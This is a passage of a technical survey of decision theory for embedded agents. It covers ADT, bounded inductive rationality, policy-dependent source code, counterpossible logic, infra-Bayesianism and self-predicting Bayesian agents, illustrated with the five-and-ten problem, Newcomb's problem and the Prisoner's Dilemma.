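ADT's main success is on the problem Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent gets $1,000 for taking action 2, plus $1,000,000 times the probability that a weak predictor assigns to the agent taking action 1. LIDT ends up with about $1,000, for the reason given above. The correct embedder puts a whole strategy into the hole, so the predictor predicts that strategy. "Always take action 1" then scores $1,000,000, and if ADT learns to use this embedder, it takes action 1.

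However, the list must already contain a good embedder. Demski and Garrabrant consider separating the agent from its world to be most of the difficulty, and here somebody has done it in advance. The list must also be finite. If it were infinite, the agent could keep pressing a button that gives it an electric shock every time, because there would always be another embedder in which the shocks stop after the next press and the rewards begin.

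The original version included a theorem that choosing the best-scoring strategy for an embedder does at least as well as every strategy on the agent's list. It assumed, among other things, that the embedders were continuous and that every strategy settled on a fixed distribution over actions. These conditions excluded most games, even guessing a sequence of bits. The theorem was also false. Suppose the agent gets 1 for making the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. "Always left" and "always right" both score 1, and the original rule for choosing between tied strategies mixes them equally. The agent and its opponent then match only half the time, so the agent averages 0.5.

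Another counterexample does not depend on ties. A predictor forecasts which of two boxes an ADT-style agent will take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny, which the agent values at $10. The embedder treats the prediction as fixed. Whichever box the agent favors, the embedder assigns a higher value to the other, so the agent takes each about half the time. It expects a little over $500 from either box but gets about $5, while a simple program that always takes the plain box gets about $500.

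Later versions dropped most of the original conditions, but it remained unclear how well they performed. In one test case, two copies of ADT play chicken. A driver scores 1 for going straight if the other swerves, 0.8 for swerving, and 0 for a crash. One embedder puts the agent's strategy in both cars, and its best strategy is to swerve with probability 0.9, for an expected score of 0.81. The other embedder changes only the agent's own car, and its best strategy is to go straight. Both pass the reality filter because they agree about what happens when ADT itself is driving. In the stable outcome found for this game, both copies use the first embedder 90% of the time. The rest of the time they both use the second, go straight and crash, so they average 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, although the expected score under each embedder is 0.81.

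A follow-up from October 2018, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, adds a filter against this. The filter compares what an embedder returns for an action with what it returns for ADT itself, conditional on ADT taking that action, and gives less weight to actions that ADT is unlikely to take. In the game of chicken, the second embedder values going straight at 0.81, but when ADT acts on that embedder, its copy also goes straight and the payoff is 0. The embedder therefore fails the filter if ADT uses it with any regularity.

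This filter may remove ADT's advantage over LIDT. An embedder that passes it must assign its recommended action a value equal to that action's conditional expectation. LIDT takes the action with the highest conditional expectation, so no embedder that passes can recommend an action with a higher value. An earlier post, *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, had raised the possibility that a stricter reality check would turn ADT into something like LIDT. ADT did well in Agent Simulates Predictor because its counterfactual expectations could differ from its conditional ones, and the new filter largely prevents this.

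### Bounded inductive rationality

Another approach is to assign no value to actions the agent does not take, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) do in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They considered having an agent maximize expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, but rejected this because of the difficulty with untaken actions, which they credit Garrabrant with pointing out. Random exploration would help, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomize.

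One of their examples is a choice between a sure 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure 1/2, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice, so it would always take the option it knew to be worse. If it took the sure 1/2, the other option would pay 1, and if it took the other option, that option would pay 0.

Oesterheld and colleagues ask only that an agent learn to do well over a long series of problems. On each round, it chooses an option and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward it will get. A hypothesis is any rule that does the same, recommending an option and promising a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) has to meet two conditions:

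- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendation, and the running total of rewards minus promises on those tests must fall without limit.

One hypothesis recommends the sure 1/2 and promises a reward of exactly 1/2. Every test delivers that reward, so by the second condition the agent can estimate less than 1/2 only finitely often. By the first condition, the agent's rewards must then average at least 1/2, which requires taking the sure 1/2 on nearly every round.

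Such agents exist, and one can be built around an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit.

Such an agent could learn about the five, worth 0.5, and the ten, worth 1, in the following way. Hypothesis F recommends the five and promises 0.9, which is too much. Hypothesis T recommends the ten and correctly promises 1. F starts with wealth 1 and T with 0.35, and each gets an allowance of 0.1 in these early rounds.

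| Round | F's bid | T's bid | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | five | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.45 | five | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | five | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | ten | 1 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | ten | 1 |

In round 1, F pays 0.9 for a reward of 0.5 and has 0.7 left, including its allowance. F keeps winning with lower bids while T saves up. In round 4, T wins for the first time, paying 0.65 and receiving 1. From then on, T can afford to bid 1 every round, and F never wins again.

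The rich trader kept LIDT from taking the ten by making claims about the ten that were never tested. This does not work in the auction, where a hypothesis can make claims only about the option it recommends and pays for them when it wins. Even if F accurately promised 0.5, T would eventually save enough to outbid it. The agent still has to try options to learn about them, but it does not need to explore at random. It tests hypotheses that promise more than it expects to get.

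The agent needs somewhat more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, so the agent would never test it.

The criterion also gives sensible results for mathematical gambles. Suppose that on each round the agent can choose either a sure payment of x or a payment equal to a distant binary digit of π. If the agent can't predict these digits better than chance, a BRIA learns to choose the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sure payment when x is above 1/2. The theorems concern only the long run, so it may bet badly at first.

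In Newcomb's problem, BRIAs learn to take one box. This follows from a theorem about options that reliably give at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes them. If the agent can efficiently identify such an option and the amount of the reward, its average reward will be at least that amount in the long run. Taking one box is such an option if the predictor is reliable, including on rounds when the agent takes one box as a test. A predictor that could not foresee the tests might leave the box empty on those rounds, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing.

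Researchers who study repeated choice usually judge an algorithm by its regret, which is how much less it earned than the best alternative would have. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent takes one box. One box pays 1/4 + p/2, and two boxes pay p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because two boxes would have paid 1. An agent that always takes two boxes has no regret but earns only 0.25, the least possible in this problem.

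When two BRIAs play a game against each other repeatedly, each averages at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed move. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of BRIAs comes arbitrarily close to it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual betrayal gives each player 1, betraying guarantees 1, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time.

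This resembles a classic result about repeated games, where players cooperate because they fear future punishment. But a BRIA cares only about the current round, so future punishment can't deter it. In the proof, the players cooperate on most rounds and set aside a few for testing. A hypothesis that recommends betrayal and promises a reward of 3 is tested only on rounds when the other player also betrays. It earns 1 each time, so its record gets steadily worse and the agent is allowed to reject it. These two agents, including the timing of their tests, were designed to produce cooperation. Other pairs that meet the same criterion betray each other almost every time.

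## Views that change what is being supposed

A robot has to take either a five-dollar bill or a ten. It knows that its source code is program A, and it takes the ten. Later it asks what would have happened if it had taken the five. In that case, A would have to return "five" on an input for which it actually returns "ten", which is a contradiction.

One response is to replace the supposition that the same program gave a different output. Two views from 2020, counterfactual nonrealism and policy-dependent source code, do this in opposite ways.

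### No fact about the other bill

According to counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken the five. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know which bill it will take, and it can use material conditionals, the "if … then" sentences of classical logic, to ask what is certain to follow from each choice. From the world's code, it can work out that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, so it takes the ten. These conditionals are useful only while the robot doesn't know its choice. Once it knows that it took the ten, "if I took the five, I got a million" is as true as "if I took the five, I got five".

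The agents that search for proofs already reason this way, so the view has the same problem with spurious counterfactuals and probably needs the chicken rule as well. The view also makes it hard to judge anyone else's decisions. An engineer with a faster computer may know what A returns before the robot does. For the engineer, the robot then has only one option, and there is no alternative to compare it with. Because the robot takes its observations as given, it would also refuse to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging.

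Some critics accept the nonrealism but think material conditionals are the wrong tool for it. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of receiving a million dollars, and a 10% chance of doing a happy dance if it gets the money. It evaluates the plan to dance by conditioning on "if I get the million, I dance". That sentence is false only when the million arrives and the agent doesn't dance, which has probability 0.45. Given that the sentence is true, the probability of the million is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. If the agent instead conditions on "if I get the million, I don't dance", the probability is 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%. The agent concludes that planning to dance would probably cost it the money.

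The reply is that an agent deciding whether to dance has already seen the million, and then conditioning on the sentence is the same as conditioning on the dance. That is correct, but it means the material conditional makes a difference only when the agent plans ahead, and there it gives the wrong answer. A nonrealist could instead use conditional probabilities and treat them as basic rather than defining them by division, so that an action with probability zero could still have an expected payoff. Something other than the division rule would then have to determine them.

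Linear logic offers another way to avoid conditionals that are true only because nobody acts on them. It treats a premise as a resource that a step of reasoning uses up. If a candy bar costs a dollar and so does a gumball, someone with one dollar can buy either but not both. The robot's turn can be treated as a resource too, with one rule that converts a turn into $5 and another that converts it into $10. Both rules stay correct whichever one the robot uses, and leaving the five on the table does not create a rule that converts a turn into nothing. The difficulty returns if the description of the world includes A itself, because A's code then determines which rule the robot will use. Whoever wrote the description still has to explain why the other rule counts as an option.

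### A different program

Policy-dependent source code still allows facts about untaken actions, but it treats supposing a different action as supposing a different program. One program can implement only one policy. If the robot had taken the five after reading that its code was A, its policy would have been different, so it would have been running a different program, B, and would have read that its code was B. On this view, the robot's original question was mistaken because it held fixed an observation that the other choice would have changed.

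On this view, the robot supposes that it is running B, which takes the five, and the world pays B $5. Separately, it supposes that it is running A, which takes the ten, and the world pays A $10. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem depends on what A's code does. It doesn't apply here, because a robot that supposes it takes the five also supposes that its code isn't A, so the chicken rule is unnecessary.

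In exchange, the robot has to give up the usual assumption that later actions cannot affect earlier observations. What it reads about its own code depends on its whole policy, including what it would do afterwards. In the case where it reads B, it should also expect to learn that its programmers wrote B and that something led them to do so. These differences go back in time to a different random event, different initial conditions or different laws of physics.

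Philosophers face a similar choice about ordinary actions in a deterministic universe. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that standard theories have to deny one of two claims that both seem true. The claims are that if you had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws of nature, and that the universe would still have begun in the same way. Gallow outlines a theory that keeps both. Under policy-dependent source code, one of them may be false.

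The view leaves open which program B is. A conservative choice is a copy of A with a single exception added for the situation at hand. This resembles how the computer scientist Judea Pearl handles counterfactuals in causal models. Another option is to imagine the most probable world in which the robot's program takes the five. That world may differ greatly from the real one, and the main objection to the view is that those differences could decide the robot's choice.

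Suppose the robot faces the same problem every day, with the ten on the left and the five on the right. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite a long history of doing better on the left. Some such programs have a built-in exception that makes them go right if, after at least N days, they have gone right on at most 1/N of them. Suppose also that one in ten of the worlds containing these programs offers rewards far higher than anything in the real world. Then by about N = 10 there is probably a program with this exception in a very attractive world. Once the real robot has gone left more than 90% of the time, that program is about to go right. Going right then looks excellent to the robot, because it would mean that it is the program in the attractive world. It goes right until it has done so on more than 10% of days, and it never learns to go left more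 than 90% of the time.

The critic who proposed this example admitted that it was loose about how such a robot would reason. The view's defender replied that any supposition about going right is strange, but that the usual one is the strangest, because the robot must imagine that maximizing its utility amounts to going right. The defender thought it easier to imagine that the robot has some other goal or isn't a maximizer at all. This is a fair point about which supposition makes more sense, but the robot still loses $5 every tenth day. The critic found the view more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to have this problem. The defender considered the theory unfinished and claimed only that it had better prospects than logical counterfactuals, because its imagined worlds are consistent.

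### Setting knowledge aside

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong argues that an agent with complete information about itself and its world has no decision to make, since only one action is consistent with what it knows. In his view, a real decision problem requires erasing some of that information, so that more than one action is consistent with what remains.

Leong's main example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. A perfect predictor puts the million in the box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, will take only that box. An agent that sees the million can therefore infer that it will take one box, so asking what it should do seems pointless. Leong erases the agent's decision, which also requires erasing the sight of the million, because the decision follows from it. Two kinds of agent can now be described consistently, and the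 one that would take a single box does better. It sees the million and gets it, while the one that would take both sees an empty box and gets $1,000.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero, so it takes the ten without exploring. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten its choice while still knowing its code.

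How much the agent erases matters. Suppose that anyone who takes one transparent box is then offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and anyone who takes both is offered a choice between nothing and $10 million. An agent that forgets it is a utility maximizer can no longer predict its second choice, so "take one box" doesn't have a definite value. Leong solves this by having the agent choose a policy for all the decisions at once. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

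A commenter objected that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly reduces the problem. Leong replied that the proposal was at an early stage, and that a rule for what to erase would at least yield consistent situations, which are easier to justify caring about than contradictory ones. The commenter also doubted that an agent always needs a consistent situation. For example, Omega might cook you dinner and serve only a dish it predicts you will eat. You should be disposed to refuse dishes you dislike, even though you would know, if you were served one, that you were going to eat it. Omega then never serves you one, so you get a better dinner without ever having to refuse.

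Leong handles cases like this by asking how a program responds to an input that represents the impossible situation. The commenter pointed out that the information may not be an input at all, since an agent can work out its own action by reasoning. This objection reflects a disagreement about who erases the information. Leong mostly takes the position of an observer who is judging whether an agent decided well and can choose what to leave out of the description. An embedded agent has no such observer and would have to find the right thing to forget by itself.

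### Choosing what to forget by what it earns

An agent can do this in at least one artificial setting, by comparing different ways of forgetting and using the one it expects to work best. The setting relies on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program itself uses the oracle. They avoid contradiction by answering some borderline questions at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced them so that game theory could treat other players as an ordinary part of an agent's environment.

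The payoff depends on the agent's action and on a hidden state. Usually the agent takes the action it assigns the highest value, but with a small probability ε the environment overrides it and picks an action at random. The agent makes one observation, which encodes both the hidden state and any override, but it doesn't know the encoding. It also receives an accurate prior over overrides, observations, actions and payoffs. The prior and the agent's behavior depend on each other, and the oracle makes them consistent.

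The agent considers every possible guess at the code. Under a given guess, it evaluates an action as follows:

1. Use the guess to infer the hidden state from the observation.
2. Forget the observation but remember the conclusion about the state.
3. Condition on taking the action.

After the second step, the agent no longer knows whether the environment will override it. Every action therefore has some chance of happening, so the agent never divides by zero. For example, suppose that green and purple both mean the ten is on the left, but green means there is no override and purple means the environment will force the agent to go right. An agent that always goes left on green never sees the result of going right on green. If it guesses that green and purple indicate the same state, it can learn from purple days what it would have received by going right.

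The agent uses whichever guess has the highest expected payoff under the prior. The prior already includes the results of acting on that guess, so this is not the wishful thinking it may look like. When there is no override, the agent's estimate for the action it takes is off by less than 4√ε times the largest possible payoff, with probability at least 1 − √ε. If ε is 0.0001, the error is below 4% of the largest payoff at least 99% of the time. The estimated payoff of the chosen guess is therefore close to what the agent actually gets. The correct code is one of the guesses, and its estimated payoff is the best achievable result, so the agent must do nearly that well.

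The proof assumes that the hidden state does not depend on the agent's policy, which rules out the predictors that make these problems hard. When the construction appeared, nobody had yet expressed the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical copies in this setting. The agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because it forgets its observation only when evaluating actions and keeps what it inferred about the state.

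### Reasoning from an impossibility

These proposals all avoid contradictory suppositions, while others accept them and try to say what follows. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible, and they disagree about whether every counterpossible is trivially true.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the dispute with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. Most people would agree that if he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, but not that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured. On the standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, both conditionals are true, because Hobbes succeeds in no possible world. Timothy Williamson defends this position, called vacuism, because it keeps the logic strong. Non-vacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false. One of them,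 Daniel Nolan, adds impossible worlds and treats every possible world as closer to ours than any impossible one, so that ordinary counterfactuals work as before.

Vacuism is no help to a robot that knows its code, since every conditional about the bill it doesn't take would then be true.

Huang and Wen think that non-vacuists have usually treated all impossibilities alike. Gold has atomic number 79 by its nature, so an atomic number of 50 is impossible for it. But people can suppose that gold has atomic number 50 and still reason with ordinary logic, and they may conclude that it would still be a metal. Supposing that a sentence and its negation are both true is different, because ordinary logic then breaks down. Their system therefore has normal worlds, which obey classical logic even if they violate the nature of gold, and anti-logical worlds, which need not obey any logic. In an anti-logical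 world, "P" can be true while "P or Q" is false.

A selection function picks the relevant worlds for each supposition, and the conditional is true if its second half holds in all of them. If the supposition is logically possible, the function can pick only normal worlds. The basic system lets the function pick no worlds, which would make the conditional trivially true again. An extended system, SCP1, requires it to pick at least one.

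This allows a counterpossible to be either true or false, but a decision maker needs to know which it is. The axioms allow a selection function that picks worlds where taking the five pays $5, and also one that picks worlds where it pays a million. If "A returns five" counts as a logical impossibility, the function may even pick a world where both payoffs are true. The robot would still need a way to calculate the right worlds from its own code, and probabilities to weigh the payoffs in them.

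### Measuring how far away the contradiction is

Proof length is one candidate for such a method. A false supposition eventually leads to a contradiction, but some of its consequences are much easier to refute than others. Counterfactual induction, a 2019 variant of logical induction, converts this difference in difficulty into prices. It was developed partly because logical inductors handle conditional probabilities poorly when the condition is very unlikely.

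Let S be the supposition and φ a possible consequence. An obvious first definition of the value of φ given S is

(length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S and φ) / (length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S)

Suppose a robot takes the five and needs 10,000 symbols to refute "I take the ten", because the proof has to go through its own code. If it also assumes that the ten pays nothing, it can derive a contradiction in 100 symbols, because the world's code directly specifies that the ten pays $10. The value of "the ten pays nothing" is 100 / 10,000, or 1%. "If I take the ten, it pays nothing" is the spurious counterfactual that led the first proof-searching agent to take the five.

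However, the definition fails when φ has nothing to do with S. In that case, neither φ nor its negation makes the contradiction easier to reach, so both get the value 1, even though their values should sum to 1. The later version changes the denominator slightly, treats the ratio as an upper limit, and adds four conditions. The values of a sentence and its negation must sum to 1, S must have the value 1, and sentences that are equivalent by propositional logic must have the same value. The value of "φ or ψ" also may not exceed the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

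The resulting values are not always probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and every group of one, two or three of them has the value 1/2. These values satisfy the conditions on sums. In any probability distribution, the probabilities of the four groups of three add up to 3, since each event belongs to three of those groups, but here their values add up to only 2. If a market priced these groups as probabilities, a trader could sell one share in each for a total of $3 and pay out only $2, the sum of their values. The market can prevent this only by using prices that are not probabilities. When the definition was published, no one had proved that values meeting all the conditions always exist.

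Even if they do, proof length remains a doubtful guide to an action's consequences. If the world's program runs a long calculation before paying out the ten, refuting "the ten pays nothing" may take as many symbols as refuting "I take the ten". The ratio is then close to 1, so the upper limit rules out nothing. Slepnev's long calculation caused the same problem for agents that trust the shortest proof.

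Proof length also depends on the choice of axioms and notation, which has nothing to do with the decision. Donald Hobson's *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs*, a series of three posts from 2019, tries to remove this dependence. Hobson represents every expression as a point in an infinite graph and connects two points if a single rewriting rule turns one into the other. One rule replaces "p" with "not not p", and another replaces "p or not p" with "true". Every tautology of propositional logic can be reached from "true", and every contradiction from "false", so finding a proof means finding a path through the graph.

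The same method works for other theories. In one of Hobson's examples, the symbol a adds one to a number, b subtracts one, and the rules say that a and b cancel out. The graph then has a separate piece for each whole number. Another theory has three symbols that act like adding 2, subtracting 3 and adding 5. Its rules look different, but its graph also has one piece for each whole number, and expressions in either theory can be translated into the other. Hobson gives an exact test for when two theories are equivalent in this way. He hopes to average over all the theories equivalent to a given one, with more weight on simpler ones. This would give a measure like proof length that doesn't depend on how the axioms are written. The series ends before defining that measure, so it does not yet assign a value to either bill.

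## Agents that learn what their own policy leads to

The proposals so far are attempts to derive the consequences of an untaken action from the agent's code, its axioms or whatever it has not forgotten. Another view is that an agent needs no separate theory of counterfactuals, because it can start with many hypotheses about how outcomes depend on its policy and learn from experience which ones to rely on. This approach needs a proof that such an agent eventually does about as well as it could have done.

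The usual proofs assume a grain of truth, meaning that the agent gives nonzero probability to a hypothesis that describes its world exactly. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold such a description. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false can still update on evidence, but it may become very confident in one of them and act badly as a result.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

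Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, tries to do without the grain-of-truth assumption. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution, so it must assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities within the set. Such a hypothesis can describe one regularity and leave everything else unspecified, so it can be true of a world the agent could never describe in full.

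The agent calculates a policy's expected reward under each distribution in the set and uses the lowest value as the policy's score. It then follows the policy with the highest score.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent chooses between two slot machines that each pay 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism sets both probabilities anew each round. The agent plays the second machine because its worst case is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. A Bayesian agent would first need a prior over the probabilities, and some priors would lead it to the first machine, though a uniform one would not. The infra-Bayesian agent stays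 with the second machine even if the first has been paying better for a long time, because the mechanism might lower the first machine's probability once the agent switches.

Planning for the worst case can make an agent inconsistent over time. The distribution that is worst before an observation may not be the worst afterwards, so the agent may abandon a plan it had good reason to make. Infra-Bayesianism deals with this through its update rule. Each member of the set consists of a distribution μ, a weight λ and a constant b, and its figure for a reward function f is

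λ × E_μ[f] + b

When the agent observes something, it removes from μ the histories that the observation rules out and adds the expected reward from those histories to b, so that they still count. It then rescales the results. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

In counterfactual mugging, this rule can lead the agent to pay. On heads, a policy of paying would have earned $10,000, so after seeing tails the agent has b = 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 for that policy. Paying now adds 0.5 × (−$100), for a total of $4,950, while refusing has a total of zero. Paying still has the higher total if the agent rescales every policy's figure in the same way.

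A hypothesis can also specify a different set of distributions for each policy, which is how infra-Bayesianism handles predictors. The agent has a list of policies with the consequences of each, including the predictor's response, so it doesn't have to suppose that its program gives an output it does not give while the rest of the world stays the same. Bell and colleagues' result about ratifiable policies does not apply, since it concerns agents that learn a value for each action.

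### An imperfect predictor

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on Newcomb's problem with these payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both | 11 | 1 |

The agent's policy is to take one box with some probability p. The predictor reads the policy and has an accuracy α between 0.5, which is guessing, and 1, which is perfect. It predicts one box with probability

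q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor predicts one box exactly as often as the agent takes one, and a guessing predictor does so half the time regardless of p. The agent gets 10 whenever the predictor expected one box, and 1 more whenever it takes both. Its expected reward is therefore

10q + (1 − p) = p(20α − 11) + 11 − 10α

This increases with p if 20α is greater than 11. One-boxing therefore earns more than two-boxing when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and at exactly 0.55 every policy earns 5.5. With a perfect predictor, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 1. With a predictor that guesses at random, they earn 5 and 6. In general, the threshold is half the sum of 1 and the ratio of the small prize to the large one. That ratio is one in ten here and one in a thousand with Nozick's figures, which is why the threshold there was 50.05%.

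Across the whole range of accuracies, the agent chose the better policy and earned the reward that the formula predicts, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

However, the agent did not have to learn anything, and its beliefs never changed. Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way predictions depend on the policy. With all of this known, there is only one distribution for each policy, so planning for the worst case makes no difference. An EDT agent with the same information would compare 10α for one box with 11 − 10α for both, and switch at the same accuracy. Aryal and colleagues argue that EDT gets the right answer for the wrong reason, because it misrepresents what causes what, but this experiment cannot distinguish EDT from their approach. Their agent did well because it was given a correct model of how the world responds to each policy. Whether an agent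 could learn such a model for itself is a harder question, and the view that learning is enough depends on the answer.

### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) keeps the grain of truth but changes what the hypotheses describe. AIXI's hypotheses are environments, which take the agent's actions as input. The paper's embedded Bayesian agent has hypotheses about universes, which give probabilities for the whole sequence of actions and observations. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

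The agent repeats three steps:

1. For each action, use the current mixture of universes to predict what follows, given that the agent takes that action. Take the action with the best expected future.
2. Observe what happens.
3. Update the probabilities of the universes on both the action and the observation.

AIXI updates only on observations. The embedded Bayesian agent also treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in, starting in the first step, when it is still only considering the action. This makes it a form of EDT. Meulemans and colleagues note that the same beliefs could be used to build a CDT agent, which wouldn't update on its actions. They chose EDT partly because it lets similar agents cooperate, and partly because today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities. So even an agent with excellent beliefs about its universe needs a rule for deriving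 the consequences of an action from those beliefs.

The choice matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma that two copies of the agent play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. The payoffs are 3 for betraying a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual betrayal and 0 for cooperating alone. The agents don't know that they are copies. Each gives probability c to the other player being an exact copy. Otherwise the other player is an unrelated program, which cooperates with probability m. Then:

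- cooperating is worth 2 × (c + (1 − c)m)
- betraying is worth 1 + 2(1 − c)m

The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates once c is above one half. Suppose c starts at 0.25, and an unrelated program would have an even chance of betraying in each of the first two rounds. Both agents betray in the first round, and c rises to 0.4 because the matching moves are evidence that they are copies. They both betray again in the second round, and c rises to 0.57. Both agents cooperate from the third round on.

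This depends on the prior. If each agent believed that at least a third of unrelated programs would go on betraying forever, c would never rise above one half, and two identical agents would betray each other in every round. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favoring simple universes should start with a high c, because describing one program twice takes about half as much information as describing two different programs.

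An agent with no beliefs about itself could also learn to cooperate here if it gave enough weight to an environment in which the other player copies its moves. It would then wrongly believe that its cooperation causes the other player's. This somewhat supports the idea that an agent doesn't need a theory of counterfactuals, since accurately predicting what accompanies each action leads to the same behavior whatever the agent believes the reason is.

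A convergence theorem applies if, for some constant C > 0, the agent's prior gives every possible history at least C times its true probability. With probability 1, the agent's predictions about the entire future then come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. The condition holds if the true universe is one of the agent's hypotheses, because C can then be that hypothesis's prior probability. The world need not be stable or repetitive, and it may contain other agents that are also learning.

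The grain of truth condition is harder to satisfy here than for an ordinary environment. The true universe contains the agent, whose actions depend on its prior, so adding the true universe to the prior may change which universe is true. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles, and also with a new predictor that can predict universes containing programs that use the same predictor. Neither runs on a real computer. Their agent is part of its universe, as Emmy is, but it does not share her other difficulty of being much smaller than the universe she reasons about.

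### An agent that does not trust its own plans

A few months earlier, Cole Wyeth had proposed a similar agent in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), which asks how an embedded agent should act without limits on computing power. The agent uses a reflective oracle to predict the joint sequence of its actions and observations, giving more weight to simpler hypotheses. It then conditions on each possible current action and takes the best one. It predicts its later actions rather than planning them.

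Predicting its own actions helps an agent because the world may interfere with it. For example, a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site might enter rooms where radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

The same caution can hold the agent back. Wyeth describes an agent on an island that wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. Once in the water, it could swim across or let itself sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that predicts its later actions may not be sure it would swim. If reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.5 and drowning is worth 0, it jumps only if it thinks it is more than 50% likely to swim. Otherwise it stays on the shore and never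 learns whether it would have swum.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing by the same rule. Wyeth later noted in the post that the proof has a gap, because the agent may underestimate actions it does not take. Wyeth suspects the theorem is false as stated.

Neither agent encounters Emmy's 0/0, because their priors give every finite history positive probability. Including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. But if the agent learns that it almost never takes some action, its prediction for that action may come mostly from unlikely universes of this kind. Wyeth considers it an open problem what happens when the action's probability gets very close to zero.

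### Untested actions and traps

The main objection to the learning view is that experience corrects only beliefs about what the agent actually does. The convergence theorem covers only histories that occur. An agent that believes any departure from its routine would be a disaster never departs from it, so it never observes anything that contradicts the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every environment and every deterministic policy, some beliefs make that policy look best and agree perfectly with everything the agent observes. Without exploration, LIDT can keep taking the five-dollar bill for the same reason.

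The obvious reply is to explore, and Kim and Lee (2026) prove in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that exploration works in one sense. Their agent directly predicts the total future reward after each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability τ it picks one at random. Given a grain of truth, its expected future reward eventually stays within any chosen margin ε of the best possible, if τ and a few other settings suit that margin. For example, exploring on one step in 10,000 is enough if the agent values a reward at 99% of the same reward one step earlier and ε is a tenth of the maximum.

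An agent that explores one step at a time can still learn about a plan that takes several steps, such as jumping and then swimming. With k actions, each has a probability of at least τ/k on every step, so any detour of L steps has a probability of at least (τ/k)^L. If the agent's predictions converge to the truth, it cannot stay badly wrong about a short detour that always has a fixed chance of happening. Kim and Lee extend this argument to an older agent that holds separate beliefs about its environment and its own policy, replacing an assumption that Wyeth had criticized. They do not prove the result for Wyeth's own agent, although Wyeth argues that with reflective oracles it makes little difference whether the two kinds of belief are separate.

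Exploration can also undo the cooperation between copies, as it did when LIDT played an opponent that tried to imitate it. Kim and Lee show that when several of their agents play together, they approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only its own policy. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between players who care little about later rounds, this equilibrium is mutual betrayal.

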